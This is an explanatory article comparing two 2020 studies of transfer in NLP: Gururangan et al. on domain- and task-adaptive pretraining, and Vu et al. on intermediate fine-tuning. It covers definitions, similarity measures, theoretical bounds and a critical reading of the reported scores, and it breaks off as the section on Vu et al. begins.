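# Domain similarity as a predictor of transfer between NLP tasks: Gururangan et al. and Vu et al. compared

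## Domains, tasks and what it means for training data to transfer

Transfer learning in natural language processing (NLP) means training a model on one body of data so that it does better on another. Almost all work with language models depends on it. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of general text, then on a much smaller amount of data for a specific task. They can also add training between these two stages, and the usual advice is to use data that resembles the task. The two standard references on that advice, both from 2020, seem to conflict, partly because they added different kinds of data. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović et al., 2020) added unlabelled text, while *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (Vu, Wang et al., 2020) added labelled tasks.

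### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the gap between them

In pretraining, the first stage, a neural network takes in unlabelled text, and training adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at predicting words. The models in both studies learnt by masked language modelling, in which the training procedure hides some words and the network predicts them from the words on either side. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the sentence "this movie is great". With "great" hidden, the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to "great". The loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. The hidden words serve as the labels, so nobody has to annotate the text.

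*BERT* (2018), which introduced the model Vu and colleagues used, selects 15% of the words in the training text for the model to predict. It replaces 80% of those words with a placeholder and 10% with random words, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It doesn't always use the placeholder because the placeholder never appears in later training. Gururangan and colleagues started from RoBERTa, a successor trained in the same general way on over 160 GB of English text.

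Fine-tuning comes second and requires labelled examples, which are texts with the right answer attached. The practitioner adds a small output layer to the pretrained network and trains the entire model on those examples. In their experiments, Vu and colleagues updated all 110 million parameters of the smaller version of BERT.

Extra training between pretraining and fine-tuning can take two forms. The first is more pretraining on unlabelled text, with the same word-prediction objective. This is called domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) when the text is a large corpus of the same kind as the task's own texts, and task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT) when it is just the task's own training texts with the labels removed. The second form is intermediate fine-tuning, where the model is fine-tuned on another labelled task (the source task), given a new output layer, and then fine-tuned on the task whose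 score is meant to improve (the target task).

Developers of recent models often use a variant of continued pretraining called midtraining. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, describe it as a phase that mixes specialised data into the general pretraining data. Under their definition, continued pretraining as in Gururangan et al. (2020) is the extreme case, with no general data in the mix.

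To put a number on whether a source task *s* helped a target task *t*, Vu and colleagues use the relative transfer gain:

$$g_{s \to t} = \frac{p_{s \to t} - p_t}{p_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the target score after ordinary fine-tuning and $p_{s \to t}$ is the score when the extra training comes first. The same formula applies when the extra training uses unlabelled text. For example, in *To Share or not to Share* (Lange, Strötgen and colleagues, 2021), a model for finding time expressions in Usenet posts had an F1 score of 60.5 (F1 combines the share of expressions found with the share of finds that were correct). Training first on the top-ranked source added 10.9 points, a relative gain of 10.9/60.5, or 18%. A negative gain means the extra training lowered the score.

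For the same gain in points, the formula gives a larger percentage when the starting score is low. A ten-point gain is 50% of a starting score of 20 but 12.5% of a starting score of 80. Scores start low when labelled data is scarce, so large percentages in low-data experiments are partly due to the small denominator.

### Domain and task

Suppose one team labels ten thousand film reviews as positive or negative, and a second team labels the same reviews by the film's subject, such as war, crime or romance. The domain is the same because the texts are identical, but the tasks differ. A model that has learnt to weigh "wonderful" against "tedious" has learnt very little about telling a war film from a romance. If the positive and negative labels are kept but the film reviews are replaced with reviews of deep fryers, the task stays the same and the domain changes. For example, "defective lid"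 is a complaint about a fryer that never comes up in a film review.

Ramponi and Plank (2020) define domain and task formally in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*. A domain is a space of possible inputs together with a probability distribution $P(X)$ over them, which describes how likely each text is to occur. A task is a set of possible labels together with $P(Y|X)$, the probability of each label for a given text. The two film-review tasks share $P(X)$ but differ in their labels and in $P(Y|X)$.

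Not everyone defines domains and tasks this way, which causes some confusion when people cite results side by side. Vu and colleagues define a task as a dataset plus a training objective, so sentiment in film reviews and sentiment in fryer reviews count as two tasks. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) includes the labelling rule in the domain, which would make the two film-review tasks two domains. Lange and colleagues treat each dataset as a pair of one task and one domain and vary the two separately, which is the clearest convention for comparing the 2020 studies. Under this convention, a domain is the kind of text a dataset comes from, by topic, genre or source. Domain similarity is how alike two bodies of text are, and task similarity is how alike two tasks are in what the model has to do, whatever text they use.

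Even so, domains lack sharp boundaries. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls the word "overloaded" and notes that topic and genre, which are usually used to define it, have no sharp definitions either. To test this, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, asked 12 annotators to sort English texts into 11 genres and ten broad topics. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement on genre was 0.53 for single sentences and 0.66 for five-sentence passages. Agreement on topic was about 0.52 at both lengths. The annotators' majority vote still matched the true source of 81% of the passages, so people can often recognise kinds of text. Most of the difficulty came from similar genres, such as textbooks, biographies and academic writing, and a researcher who describes a corpus as "in-domain"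 has chosen where to draw the line between them.

### Two relations that share a name

"Domain similarity" can refer to either of two comparisons, and they have opposite implications.

The first similarity is between the extra training data and the target task's texts, and closer data should help more. If the target consists of biomedical abstracts, for example, further training on biomedical papers should help more than further training on product reviews.

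The second relation is between the original pretraining corpus and the target's texts. Closeness here is a reason to expect less benefit from further training. A model that has already seen millions of news articles probably has little left to learn from more news, even if the target task is about news. Gururangan and colleagues checked this relation before training any models, and expected DAPT to help more in domains further from RoBERTa's pretraining text. In the same experiment, gains can therefore increase with similarity in the first relation and decrease with similarity in the second.

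Liu and colleagues put both relations into one formula, which they call proximity advantage:

$$PA(M \to T) = \text{prox}(M, T) - \text{prox}(C4, T)$$

*M* is the midtraining mixture, *T* the target dataset and C4 the general web text used for pretraining; "prox" is a similarity score computed from word counts. The proximity advantage is large only when the midtraining mixture is close to the target and C4 is not. The experiments used models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters and tested five mixtures on four targets. In the largest model, mixing in code cut the loss on Python code from 2.174 to 1.888, and mixing in mathematics cut the loss on maths problems from 0.942 to 0.851. On the other two targets, general instructions and science questions, no mixture changed the loss by more than 0.018. Across all pairs of mixture and target, the correlation between proximity advantage and improvement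 was 0.869 in the smallest model and weaker in larger ones.

Timing may well have inflated that correlation. To avoid repeating data, Liu and colleagues introduced the code mixture at step 6,000 of about 61,000, the mathematics mixture at step 20,000 and the other three at step 40,000. The two mixtures that worked were therefore also used for longest, and Liu and colleagues find that timing matters a lot. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the early code mixture didn't help with science questions.

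### Measuring how alike two bodies of text are

Vocabulary overlap is the simplest measure. Gururangan and colleagues listed the 10,000 most frequent words in a sample from each domain, leaving out stopwords such as "the" and "of", and computed the percentage that two lists share. Here is the same count on invented lists of ten words:

| Text | Most frequent words |
|---|---|
| Film reviews | film, plot, actor, scene, director, great, boring, watch, story, ending |
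| Book reviews | book, plot, author, chapter, character, great, boring, read, story, ending |
| In both | plot, great, boring, story, ending |

If two ten-word lists share five words, their overlap is 50%. The Jaccard index, a common alternative, divides the five shared words by the 15 distinct words across both lists, which gives 33%. Overlap figures from different papers are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

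Overlap ignores how often each word occurs. Suppose two corpora contain only the words "plot" and "battery", and the first uses "plot" 90% of the time while the second uses "battery" 90% of the time. Their overlap is 100%, though one is plainly about stories and the other about gadgets. A divergence between word distributions picks this up. The most common is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution, *P* and *Q*, with their average *M*:

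$$D_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P \| M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q \| M), \qquad D_{KL}(P \| M) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{M(x)}$$

The measure runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for corpora with no word in common, when logarithms are taken to base 2. The plot-and-battery pair scores 0.53. Comparing each distribution with the average of the two also avoids dividing by zero when a word is missing from one corpus.

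The third approach uses the network's own representations. Vu and colleagues run every input text in a dataset through BERT before any fine-tuning, average the vectors that BERT produces for the words, and then average over all the texts. The result is one vector for the whole dataset, which they call TextEmb. They compare two such vectors by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\vec p, \vec q) = \frac{\vec p \cdot \vec q}{\|\vec p\| \, \|\vec q\|}$$

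This is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. The calculation doesn't use labels, so the two film-review tasks would have identical vectors and a similarity of exactly 1, as they would on the other two measures.

Which measure is best? Ramesh Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, compared 12 of them over 130 pairs of domains. They trained a model in one domain, tested it unchanged in another, and checked how well each measure tracked the loss in score. These are some of the correlations:

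| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Named entities | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Vocabulary overlap | −0.44 | −0.46 | −0.57 |
| Cosine | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The sign for overlap is negative because more overlap goes with a smaller drop. Simple word counts predicted the drop respectably, and cosine predicted it badly. It would be unfair to count this against TextEmb, because Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues computed cosine between individual texts, not dataset averages, and were predicting the damage from a change of domain, not the benefit of extra training. Liu and colleagues also had trouble with embeddings, which gave implausible similarities between code and ordinary language, and they went back to word counts.

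A model's score may also drop because the target domain is harder, and not only because it is distant from the source domain. Suppose a model trained on film reviews scores 90 on film reviews and 78 on tweets, while a model trained on tweets scores 80 on tweets. The film-review model scores 12 points lower on tweets than on film reviews, but only 2 points lower than the model trained on tweets. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) separates these two measures and finds that divergence predicts the shortfall against a model trained on the target domain better than it predicts the drop from the model's score on its own domain.

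### Why similar text ought to help, and when it need not

The theoretical case for domain similarity comes from Ben-David and colleagues. They consider a classifier *h* that has learnt from source data only and ask how often it will be wrong on target data. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the amount of unlabelled text grows, their answer is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

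The left side is the error on the target, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error on the source. The middle term measures the distance between the two distributions of inputs. Two classifiers may disagree more often on texts from one domain than on texts from the other, and *d* is twice the largest such gap for any pair of classifiers the learner could choose. In practice, researchers approximate *d* by training a classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If that classifier does no better than chance, the domains are close. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier available to the learner can achieve.

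The proof compares *h* with the best joint classifier, *h\**. On target texts, the error rate of *h* is at most the error rate of *h\** plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most half of *d* higher than their disagreement rate on source texts, which is in turn at most the sum of their source error rates. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

With a source error of 0.10, a *d* of 0.10 and a λ of 0.04, the target error is at most 0.19. Similar text should help in the precise sense that it shrinks the middle term and so lowers this upper bound. Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea on Amazon reviews, with clothing reviews as the target, and found that training on more distant product types gave higher target error. They expected λ to be small because many of the words used for praise and complaint are the same across products.

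Suppose the source task for the film reviews is now "positive or not" and the target task is "war film or not". The texts are identical, so *d* is zero. If half the reviews are positive, half concern war films, and the two properties are independent, the two sets of labels disagree on half of the reviews. On each of those, any classifier must be wrong about one task or the other. So λ is 0.5, and a perfect sentiment classifier does no better than chance on the target task, even though the domains are identical.

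Less contrived cases occur within what looks like a single task. Lange and colleagues point out that two standard guidelines for marking time expressions disagree about whether to include a preceding word such as "in". A model that follows one guideline perfectly will make errors under the other, however similar the texts are. Comparing unlabelled text cannot reveal this disagreement, because estimating λ requires labels from the target.

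This only partly carries over to the 2020 experiments. The bound is an upper limit on error, so very different text may still transfer well even when the bound is large. It also concerns a classifier trained on the source and applied to the target without further training. In intermediate fine-tuning, the model gets a new output layer and then trains on target labels, so the two tasks' labels need not agree. The source task can help by giving the network a better starting point. In DAPT, the extra data has no task labels.

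Ben-David and colleagues also analyse learners that combine source data with some labelled target data. Past a certain number of target examples, their bound is lowest when the learner ignores the source data, however much of it there is. With values close to those of their review experiments, the threshold was about 3,130 examples. That figure is for a linear classifier on 1,600 word features and would be different for BERT, but the result is a reason to expect extra training data to matter most where target labels are few.

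## Gururangan et al.: continued pretraining on text from the target's domain

Researchers already knew by 2020 that further pretraining on text from a specialised field could help a model with tasks in that field. But most earlier studies had covered a single domain and had started from models trained on less varied text than RoBERTa's. Gururangan and colleagues asked whether a task's domain still matters when the starting model has been trained on a mix of books, news, web pages and encyclopaedia articles. They also asked how the answer depends on the number of labelled examples and on how far the task's domain is from the original pretraining text.

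### Four domains and eight tasks

Gururangan et al. collected unlabelled text from four domains: 2.68 million biomedical papers, 2.22 million computer science papers, 11.9 million news articles and 24.75 million Amazon reviews. The reviews came to 11 GB, and each of the other three corpora to between 39 and 48 GB. For each corpus, they took a copy of RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa, and continued its masked language modelling on that corpus for 12,500 steps, about one pass through the text. They then fine-tuned the original model and the four adapted models on two classification tasks from each domain.

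| Domain | Task | What the model has to decide | Labelled training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | ChemProt | How a chemical and a protein are related (13 classes) | 4,169 | 3,469 |
| Biomedical | RCT | What role a sentence plays in a medical abstract (5) | 180,000 | 30,135 |
| Computer science | ACL-ARC | Why a paper cites another paper (6) | 1,688 | 139 |
| Computer science | SciERC | How two scientific terms are related (7) | 3,219 | 974 |
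| News | HyperPartisan | Whether an article is extremely partisan (2) | 515 | 65 |
| News | AGNews | What topic an article is about (4) | 115,000 | 7,600 |
| Reviews | Helpfulness | Whether a product review is helpful (2) | 115,251 | 25,000 |
| Reviews | IMDB | Whether a film review is positive (2) | 20,000 | 25,000 |

The paper's list of datasets gives 18,040 for RCT, apparently a misprint. Its text gives 180,000, as do the names of the downloadable models listed in *Code associated with the Don't Stop Pretraining ACL 2020 paper* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020).

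Each score is an average over five fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, which set things like the order of the training examples. For ChemProt and RCT, the score is F1 over all examples pooled. For the other six tasks, it is macro-F1, which averages the F1 of each class with equal weight, so a few examples in a rare class can change the score a lot.

### How far each domain is from RoBERTa's pretraining text

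Nobody had released RoBERTa's pretraining text, so Gururangan and colleagues compared each domain's vocabulary with a sample from similar sources: books, stories, Wikipedia and RealNews, a large collection of news articles. News and reviews overlapped strongly with this sample, but biomedical and computer science papers overlapped much less, suggesting that these two domains had the most to gain from DAPT.

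The overlap for news is high partly because RealNews was also the source of their news domain. The conclusion is still very likely right, because 76 GB of the model's 160 GB of pretraining text was news, according to *RoBERTa* (2019), the paper that introduced it. That was 63 million articles, about five times as many as DAPT added.

A second check used each model's loss on text it hadn't trained on. The table gives this loss for RoBERTa and the four adapted models. "General" is a sample of text from sources similar to those of RoBERTa's original pretraining text.

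| Model | General | Biomedical | Computer science | News | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.19 | 1.32 | 1.63 | 1.08 | 2.10 |
| Adapted to biomedical papers | 1.63 | 0.99 | 1.63 | 1.69 | 2.59 |
| Adapted to computer science papers | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.92 | 2.78 |
| Adapted to news | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| Adapted to reviews | 2.07 | 2.23 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 1.93 |

If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 1.32 means the model gave the right word a geometric mean probability of about 27%, and a loss of 0.99 means 37%. So DAPT made the model clearly better at predicting biomedical text. The improvement was similar for computer science and smaller for reviews. On news the loss rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16, so training on another 39 GB of news did not make RoBERTa better at predicting news.

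Vocabulary and RoBERTa's loss give different rankings of how far each domain is from the pretraining text. Reviews are close to it in vocabulary but have the highest loss. Biomedical papers have a distant vocabulary but a loss not far above the general sample's. The loss on reviews is probably high partly because they are much shorter than the other documents, which leaves less context for guessing a hidden word. Gururangan and colleagues also say that the loss of a model adapted to one domain and tested on another is in some cases "a noisy predictor of domain similarity".

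In the same table, every adapted model got worse at general text, the news model least and the reviews model most. None got better at another domain's text, though the biomedical model did as well on computer science papers as the model before adaptation. Gururangan's dissertation, *Data-Centric Methods for Decentralizing Large Language Models* (2024), reports the same side effect when adapting later models to papers about COVID-19 or to old books. Giving the new domain its own block of parameters and freezing the rest prevented the decline.

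### What DAPT did to the task scores

The next table shows scores on the test sets and on the development sets, which are separate labelled examples that researchers use while building a system. Development scores tend to be slightly too high because researchers use them to make decisions such as when to stop training, but they are still a useful second measurement of the same comparison. "Wrong domain" is a control described below.

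| Task | Test: RoBERTa | Test: DAPT | Test: wrong domain | Dev.: RoBERTa | Dev.: DAPT | Dev.: wrong domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 80.9 |
| RCT | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 88.1 | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| ACL-ARC | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 71.3 | 73.2 | 68.1 |
| SciERC | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| HyperPartisan | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 79.1 | 71.6 |
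| AGNews | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| Helpfulness | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 65.5 |
| IMDB | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 93.8 |

DAPT raised seven of the eight test scores and left AGNews unchanged at 93.9. The average gain was 2.75 points, but more than half of the total gain came from ACL-ARC, where the score rose from 63.0 to 75.4.

That one number deserves little weight, because the gain on ACL-ARC's development set was only 1.9 points. The adapted model scored about the same on both sets, so nearly all of the difference comes from the unadapted model, which scored 71.3 on the development set and 63.0 on the test set. With 139 test examples spread over six classes, chance in which examples were selected can easily produce a gap like this. Averaging over five seeds doesn't remove the problem, because all five runs are tested on the same 139 citations.

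The HyperPartisan result is even less reliable. The test set has 65 articles, so a single article changes the score by about 1.5 points, and the gain from DAPT was 1.6. The standard deviation over seeds was 5.9. Some fine-tuning runs on this tiny dataset failed, and Gururangan and colleagues replaced those "degenerate" seeds with new ones. On the development set, DAPT lowered the score by almost five points. Gururangan and colleagues took the test gain as a sign that DAPT may help even in domains close to RoBERTa's pretraining text, but the evidence is too weak to support that.

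The results are steadier without these two tasks. On the other six, DAPT still gave a modest improvement, averaging 1.3 points on the test sets and 1.2 on the development sets.

Average gains on the test sets roughly followed the order predicted by the vocabulary analysis, with more distant domains gaining more. They were about 8 points in computer science, 1.4 in biomedicine, 0.9 in reviews and 0.8 in news. But both computer science tasks have few labelled examples, and the four tasks with at most about 5,000 labels gained 5 points on average, compared with about half a point for the four larger ones. Distance made no visible difference among the larger tasks, since RCT, from a distant domain, gained 0.4 points, the same as IMDB.

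Gururangan and colleagues also tested DAPT on RCT-500, a version of RCT with only 500 training examples. DAPT raised the score by 3.2 points, from 79.3 to 82.5, compared with 0.4 points on the full training set. The domain and task were the same, so the difference reflects the amount of labeled data. A good part of DAPT's apparent advantage in distant domains may therefore be due to small datasets, and eight tasks are too few to separate the two effects.

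Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, had already looked for an effect of domain distance and found none. They trained and tested a BERT model on each of five domains in MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each domain, they also computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its word distribution and that of the books and Wikipedia articles used to pretrain BERT.

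| | Telephone calls | Government | Travel | Fiction | *Slate* magazine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from BERT's pretraining text | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy (%) | 84.4 | 86.7 | 86.1 | 84.5 | 80.9 |

*Slate* had the lowest accuracy, although it was one of the two closest domains. If distance hurt, telephone calls should have had the lowest. The correlation between the rows is about +0.54, whereas the distance hypothesis predicts a negative correlation. But with only five domains, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed quite a strong effect. Gururangan and colleagues mention this result in a footnote and suggest that it might be specific to MultiNLI.

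I don't think the two papers conflict. Peters and colleagues did no further pretraining, so they measured how well a model performs in a distant domain, while the prediction about DAPT is about how much DAPT improves the model's performance there. Accuracy also depends on how hard each domain's sentence pairs are.

Peters and colleagues did find that the kind of task mattered. They mainly compared fine-tuning all of BERT with keeping it frozen and training a new network on top. Fine-tuning was better by 6.7 points on detecting paraphrases and 4.2 on rating how similar two sentences are, but by only 0.2 on finding names. They suggest that the first two tasks resemble one of BERT's pretraining objectives, judging whether one sentence follows another. They acknowledge that the reason may instead be that BERT's architecture is well suited to comparing sentences.

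### Adapting to the wrong domain

DAPT gives the model more training as well as more relevant text, and either could have produced the gains. For each task, Gururangan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a model adapted to a different domain, using vocabulary overlap to choose one distant from the task's own. They used the reviews model for the biomedical tasks, the news model for the computer science tasks, the computer science model for the news tasks and the biomedical model for the review tasks.

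Continued pretraining on the task's domain (DAPT) gave better results than continued pretraining on an irrelevant domain on all eight tasks, in both the test and development sets, so more training alone doesn't explain DAPT's effect. If the choice of domain made no difference, eight wins out of eight would happen about once in 256 tries. Some of the margins are small compared with the variation between seeds, but the consistency makes this the most solid result in the study.

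Continued pretraining on the wrong domain usually lowered scores compared with no extra pretraining. ChemProt fell from 81.9 to 79.4 and HyperPartisan from 86.6 to 76.4. On the test sets, the two exceptions were ACL-ARC (63.0 to 66.4) and SciERC (77.3 to 79.2), which Gururangan and colleagues took as a hint that any additional pretraining can sometimes help. The development sets don't support this, because pretraining on the wrong domain lowered ACL-ARC by 3.2 points there and left SciERC practically unchanged.

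The choice of wrong domain also matters. The losses in the earlier table give an idea of how much worse each control model had become on the target domain's text. Compared with RoBERTa, the loss on that text was higher by 0.91 for the biomedical tasks, 0.84 for the news tasks, 0.49 for the review tasks and only 0.19 for the computer science tasks. The two exceptions are the computer science tasks. ChemProt, by contrast, was paired with the model adapted to Amazon reviews, which had the highest loss of all the models on every kind of text except reviews.

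Some of the harm from "irrelevant" data may therefore come from the data being narrow. News covers many subjects, and training on it leaves a model fairly general. Gururangan later found something similar in models with a separate component for each domain. The components trained on news and on general web text worked much better on other domains than the one trained on biomedical papers.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested the news model on the two review tasks, where it did no worse than plain RoBERTa. It scored 65.5 on Helpfulness, compared with 65.1 for plain RoBERTa, and both models scored 95.0 on IMDB. News and reviews share 40% of their frequent words, and the paper includes pairs of texts that could almost have come from either source, such as an IMDB review and a news article that both recommend the 1940 film *The Shop Around the Corner*.

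This extra run makes reviews the one domain with three grades of similarity:

| Text used for further pretraining | Helpfulness | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 66.5 | 95.4 |
| News | 65.5 | 95.0 |
| Biomedical papers | 65.1 | 94.1 |

As domain similarity predicts, the scores fall when the text is less similar to the target's domain. The differences on Helpfulness are well within the noise, and those on IMDB are small but larger than the variation between seeds.

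### The task's own text, and the swap

A dataset usually covers a small part of its domain. ChemProt, for example, consists of abstracts of recent, high-impact articles from hand-selected categories of PubMed, the database of biomedical literature. Gururangan and colleagues therefore guessed that task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT), which uses only the dataset's own text, might help. They made 100 passes over that text, hiding a different random selection of words each time. They also tried domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) followed by TAPT.

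| Task | RoBERTa | DAPT | TAPT | DAPT, then TAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | 81.9 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| RCT | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| ACL-ARC | 63.0 | 75.4 | 67.4 | 75.6 |
| SciERC | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| HyperPartisan | 86.6 | 88.2 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| AGNews | 93.9 | 93.9 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Helpfulness | 65.1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| IMDB | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.6 |

TAPT raised every test score and beat DAPT on five of the eight tasks, using a tiny fraction of the text. On the development sets, it raised six scores and slightly lowered those for ChemProt and HyperPartisan. Combining the two methods gave the best score on every task except HyperPartisan, where the difference is meaningless. DAPT on 39 GB of news had not helped on AGNews, but TAPT on the dataset's own articles added 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.2 over seeds. Apparently RoBERTa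 could still gain from the particular kind of news in this dataset, though not from more news in general.

Gururangan and colleagues then swapped the texts. They adapted a model to the texts of one task, fine-tuned it on the other task from the same domain, and concluded that TAPT is harmful when applied across tasks. These are the test scores for the four scientific tasks, with the wrong-domain control repeated for comparison:

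| Task | RoBERTa | TAPT on its own texts | TAPT on the other task's texts | Wrong domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProt | 81.9 | 82.6 | 80.4 | 79.4 |
| RCT | 87.2 | 87.7 | 87.1 | 86.9 |
| ACL-ARC | 63.0 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 66.4 |
| SciERC | 77.3 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 79.2 |

Every task did worse after pretraining on the other task's texts than on its own. ChemProt scored 80.4 after pretraining on RCT's texts, lower than with no extra pretraining, even though both tasks use biomedical abstracts. A shared domain therefore does not guarantee a benefit.

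"Harmful" is a bit strong as a general description. Compared with plain RoBERTa, the swap made ChemProt's score fall by 1.5 points and RCT's by almost nothing, while the two computer science tasks scored slightly higher. On ACL-ARC's development set, the swapped model scored 74.0, against 73.2 for the model adapted to the task's own texts. For the computer science tasks, text from another computer science task did no better than news, but the comparison isn't fair because TAPT uses a few thousand short passages and the news model had trained on millions of articles. SciERC gained about two points from each of the three kinds of text, so its gain from TAPT may have little to do with which text was used.

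TAPT never uses labels, so the difference between sorting sentences by role and classifying chemical relations can't be what lowered ChemProt's score in the swap. The swap therefore doesn't show that task similarity matters more than domain similarity. The cause must be in the texts, or in the effect of training on a small set of them 100 times. Reports of medical trials and abstracts about chemicals and proteins are both biomedical, but they are not very alike. The swap is better evidence that "biomedical" is too coarse a category than that similarity of text doesn't matter.

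### Nearest neighbours against random text

If the domain is too coarse, one remedy is to select the text in it that most resembles the task's. Gururangan and colleagues took a million sentences from the domain and used VAMPIRE, a small, fast model that ignores word order, to turn them and the task's sentences into vectors. For each task sentence, they selected the 50, 150 or 500 nearest domain sentences, added them to the task's texts and continued pretraining on the combined text. As a control, they instead added 50 random domain sentences per task sentence.

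| Text for further pretraining | ChemProt: test / dev. | RCT-500: test / dev. | ACL-ARC: test / dev. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9 / 83.2 | 79.3 / 80.3 | 63.0 / 71.3 |
| Task's own (TAPT) | 82.6 / 83.0 | 79.8 / 80.5 | 67.4 / 73.2 |
| Own + 50 random | 81.9 / 83.3 | 80.6 / 81.6 | 69.7 / 78.7 |
| Own + 50 nearest | 83.3 / 83.3 | 80.8 / 81.7 | 70.7 / 70.1 |
| Own + 150 nearest | 83.2 / 83.3 | 81.2 / 81.9 | 73.3 / 78.5 |
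| Own + 500 nearest | 83.3 / 84.5 | 81.7 / 82.6 | 75.5 / 77.4 |
| Whole domain (DAPT) | 84.2 / 84.1 | 82.5 / 83.5 | 75.4 / 73.2 |

On the test sets, 50 nearest neighbours beat 50 random sentences by 1.4, 0.2 and 1.0 points. On the development sets, the advantage was 0, 0.1 and −8.6 points. The last figure is from ACL-ARC and mostly reflects how noisy that task is. RCT-500 gives the most reliable comparison because its development and test sets each have over 30,000 examples, and choosing the nearest sentences made almost no difference there.

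Taking more neighbours helped on RCT-500 in both sets. But going from 50 to 500 neighbours also means up to ten times as much text, and the larger sizes had no random control, so the improvement could come from quantity alone.

There is a cleaner test of closeness in the same paper. RCT-500 leaves almost 180,000 training sentences without labels, and these come from exactly the same source as the 500 that remain. Gururangan and colleagues used them for further pretraining and called this curated TAPT. It happens to match the 500-neighbour version very closely in size:

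| Text for RCT-500 | Documents | Size | Training steps | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 nearest neighbours | 185,000 | 24 MB | 9,000 | 81.7 |
| Curated TAPT | 180,000 | 27 MB | 8,800 | 83.4 |
| DAPT | 25 million | 47 GB | 12,500 | 82.5 |

With the amount of text and training nearly equal, pretraining on text from the task's own source scored 1.7 points higher than pretraining on the nearest neighbours from the wider domain, with standard deviations of only 0.3 and 0.4. It also beat DAPT, which used more than a thousand times as much text. This strongly supports the idea that closer text helps more, at least for one task. It also suggests that VAMPIRE's measure missed part of what makes text close. Sentences from medical abstracts have a typical form as well as typical words, and a model that ignores word order may not capture that form.

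Gururangan and colleagues recommend that dataset creators also release the unlabelled text left over from collection. Where no such text is available, TAPT is the low-compute option. On RCT-500 it trained nearly 60 times faster than DAPT, but it raised the score by only half a point.

### Training on the text and the task together

In all of these experiments the extra pretraining ends before training on labels begins. Dery, Michel and colleagues (2021), in *Should We Be Pre-Training?*, did both at once. They rebuilt the biomedical and computer science corpora and used three tasks with few labels, including ACL-ARC and SciERC. Their model minimises a weighted sum of losses:

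$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = w^* \mathcal{L}_{T^*} + \sum_i w_i \mathcal{L}_{T_i}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{T^*}$ is the loss on the labelled target task, each $\mathcal{L}_{T_i}$ is the word-prediction loss on one body of unlabelled text, and the weights add up to 1. Training on the combined loss gave significantly better results on all three tasks than doing the pretraining first. The researcher can also watch the target score throughout and stop when it levels off, which isn't possible during DAPT because the model hasn't started on the task yet.

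In a second version the weights change during training. After each step, the weight of a body of text goes up if its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the loss on held-out target examples, and down if the two point in opposite directions:

$$\Delta w_i \propto \nabla \mathcal{L}_{T_i} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}^{\text{val}}_{T^*}$$

At first this put all the weight on the target task, because training on a task is the quickest way to improve at it in the next step. Dery and colleagues fixed this by measuring the held-out loss through a separate output layer, and the scores improved further. Like vocabulary overlap, the dot product estimates how useful a body of text is for a given task, but it also takes the labels into account and can change as the model learns.

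## Vu et al.: transfer among 33 labelled tasks

Intermediate fine-tuning is an alternative to DAPT and TAPT that uses labelled data. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) tested it in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs* on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language-understanding tasks. It raised BERT's average test score from 80.4 to 81.8, and they recommended trying several source tasks that are closely related to the target and have plenty of data. Vu and colleagues treat this as advice to choose sources by size, omitting relatedness. They tested far more pairs of tasks than Phang et al., including many that look unrelated.

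### Three classes of tasks and three settings
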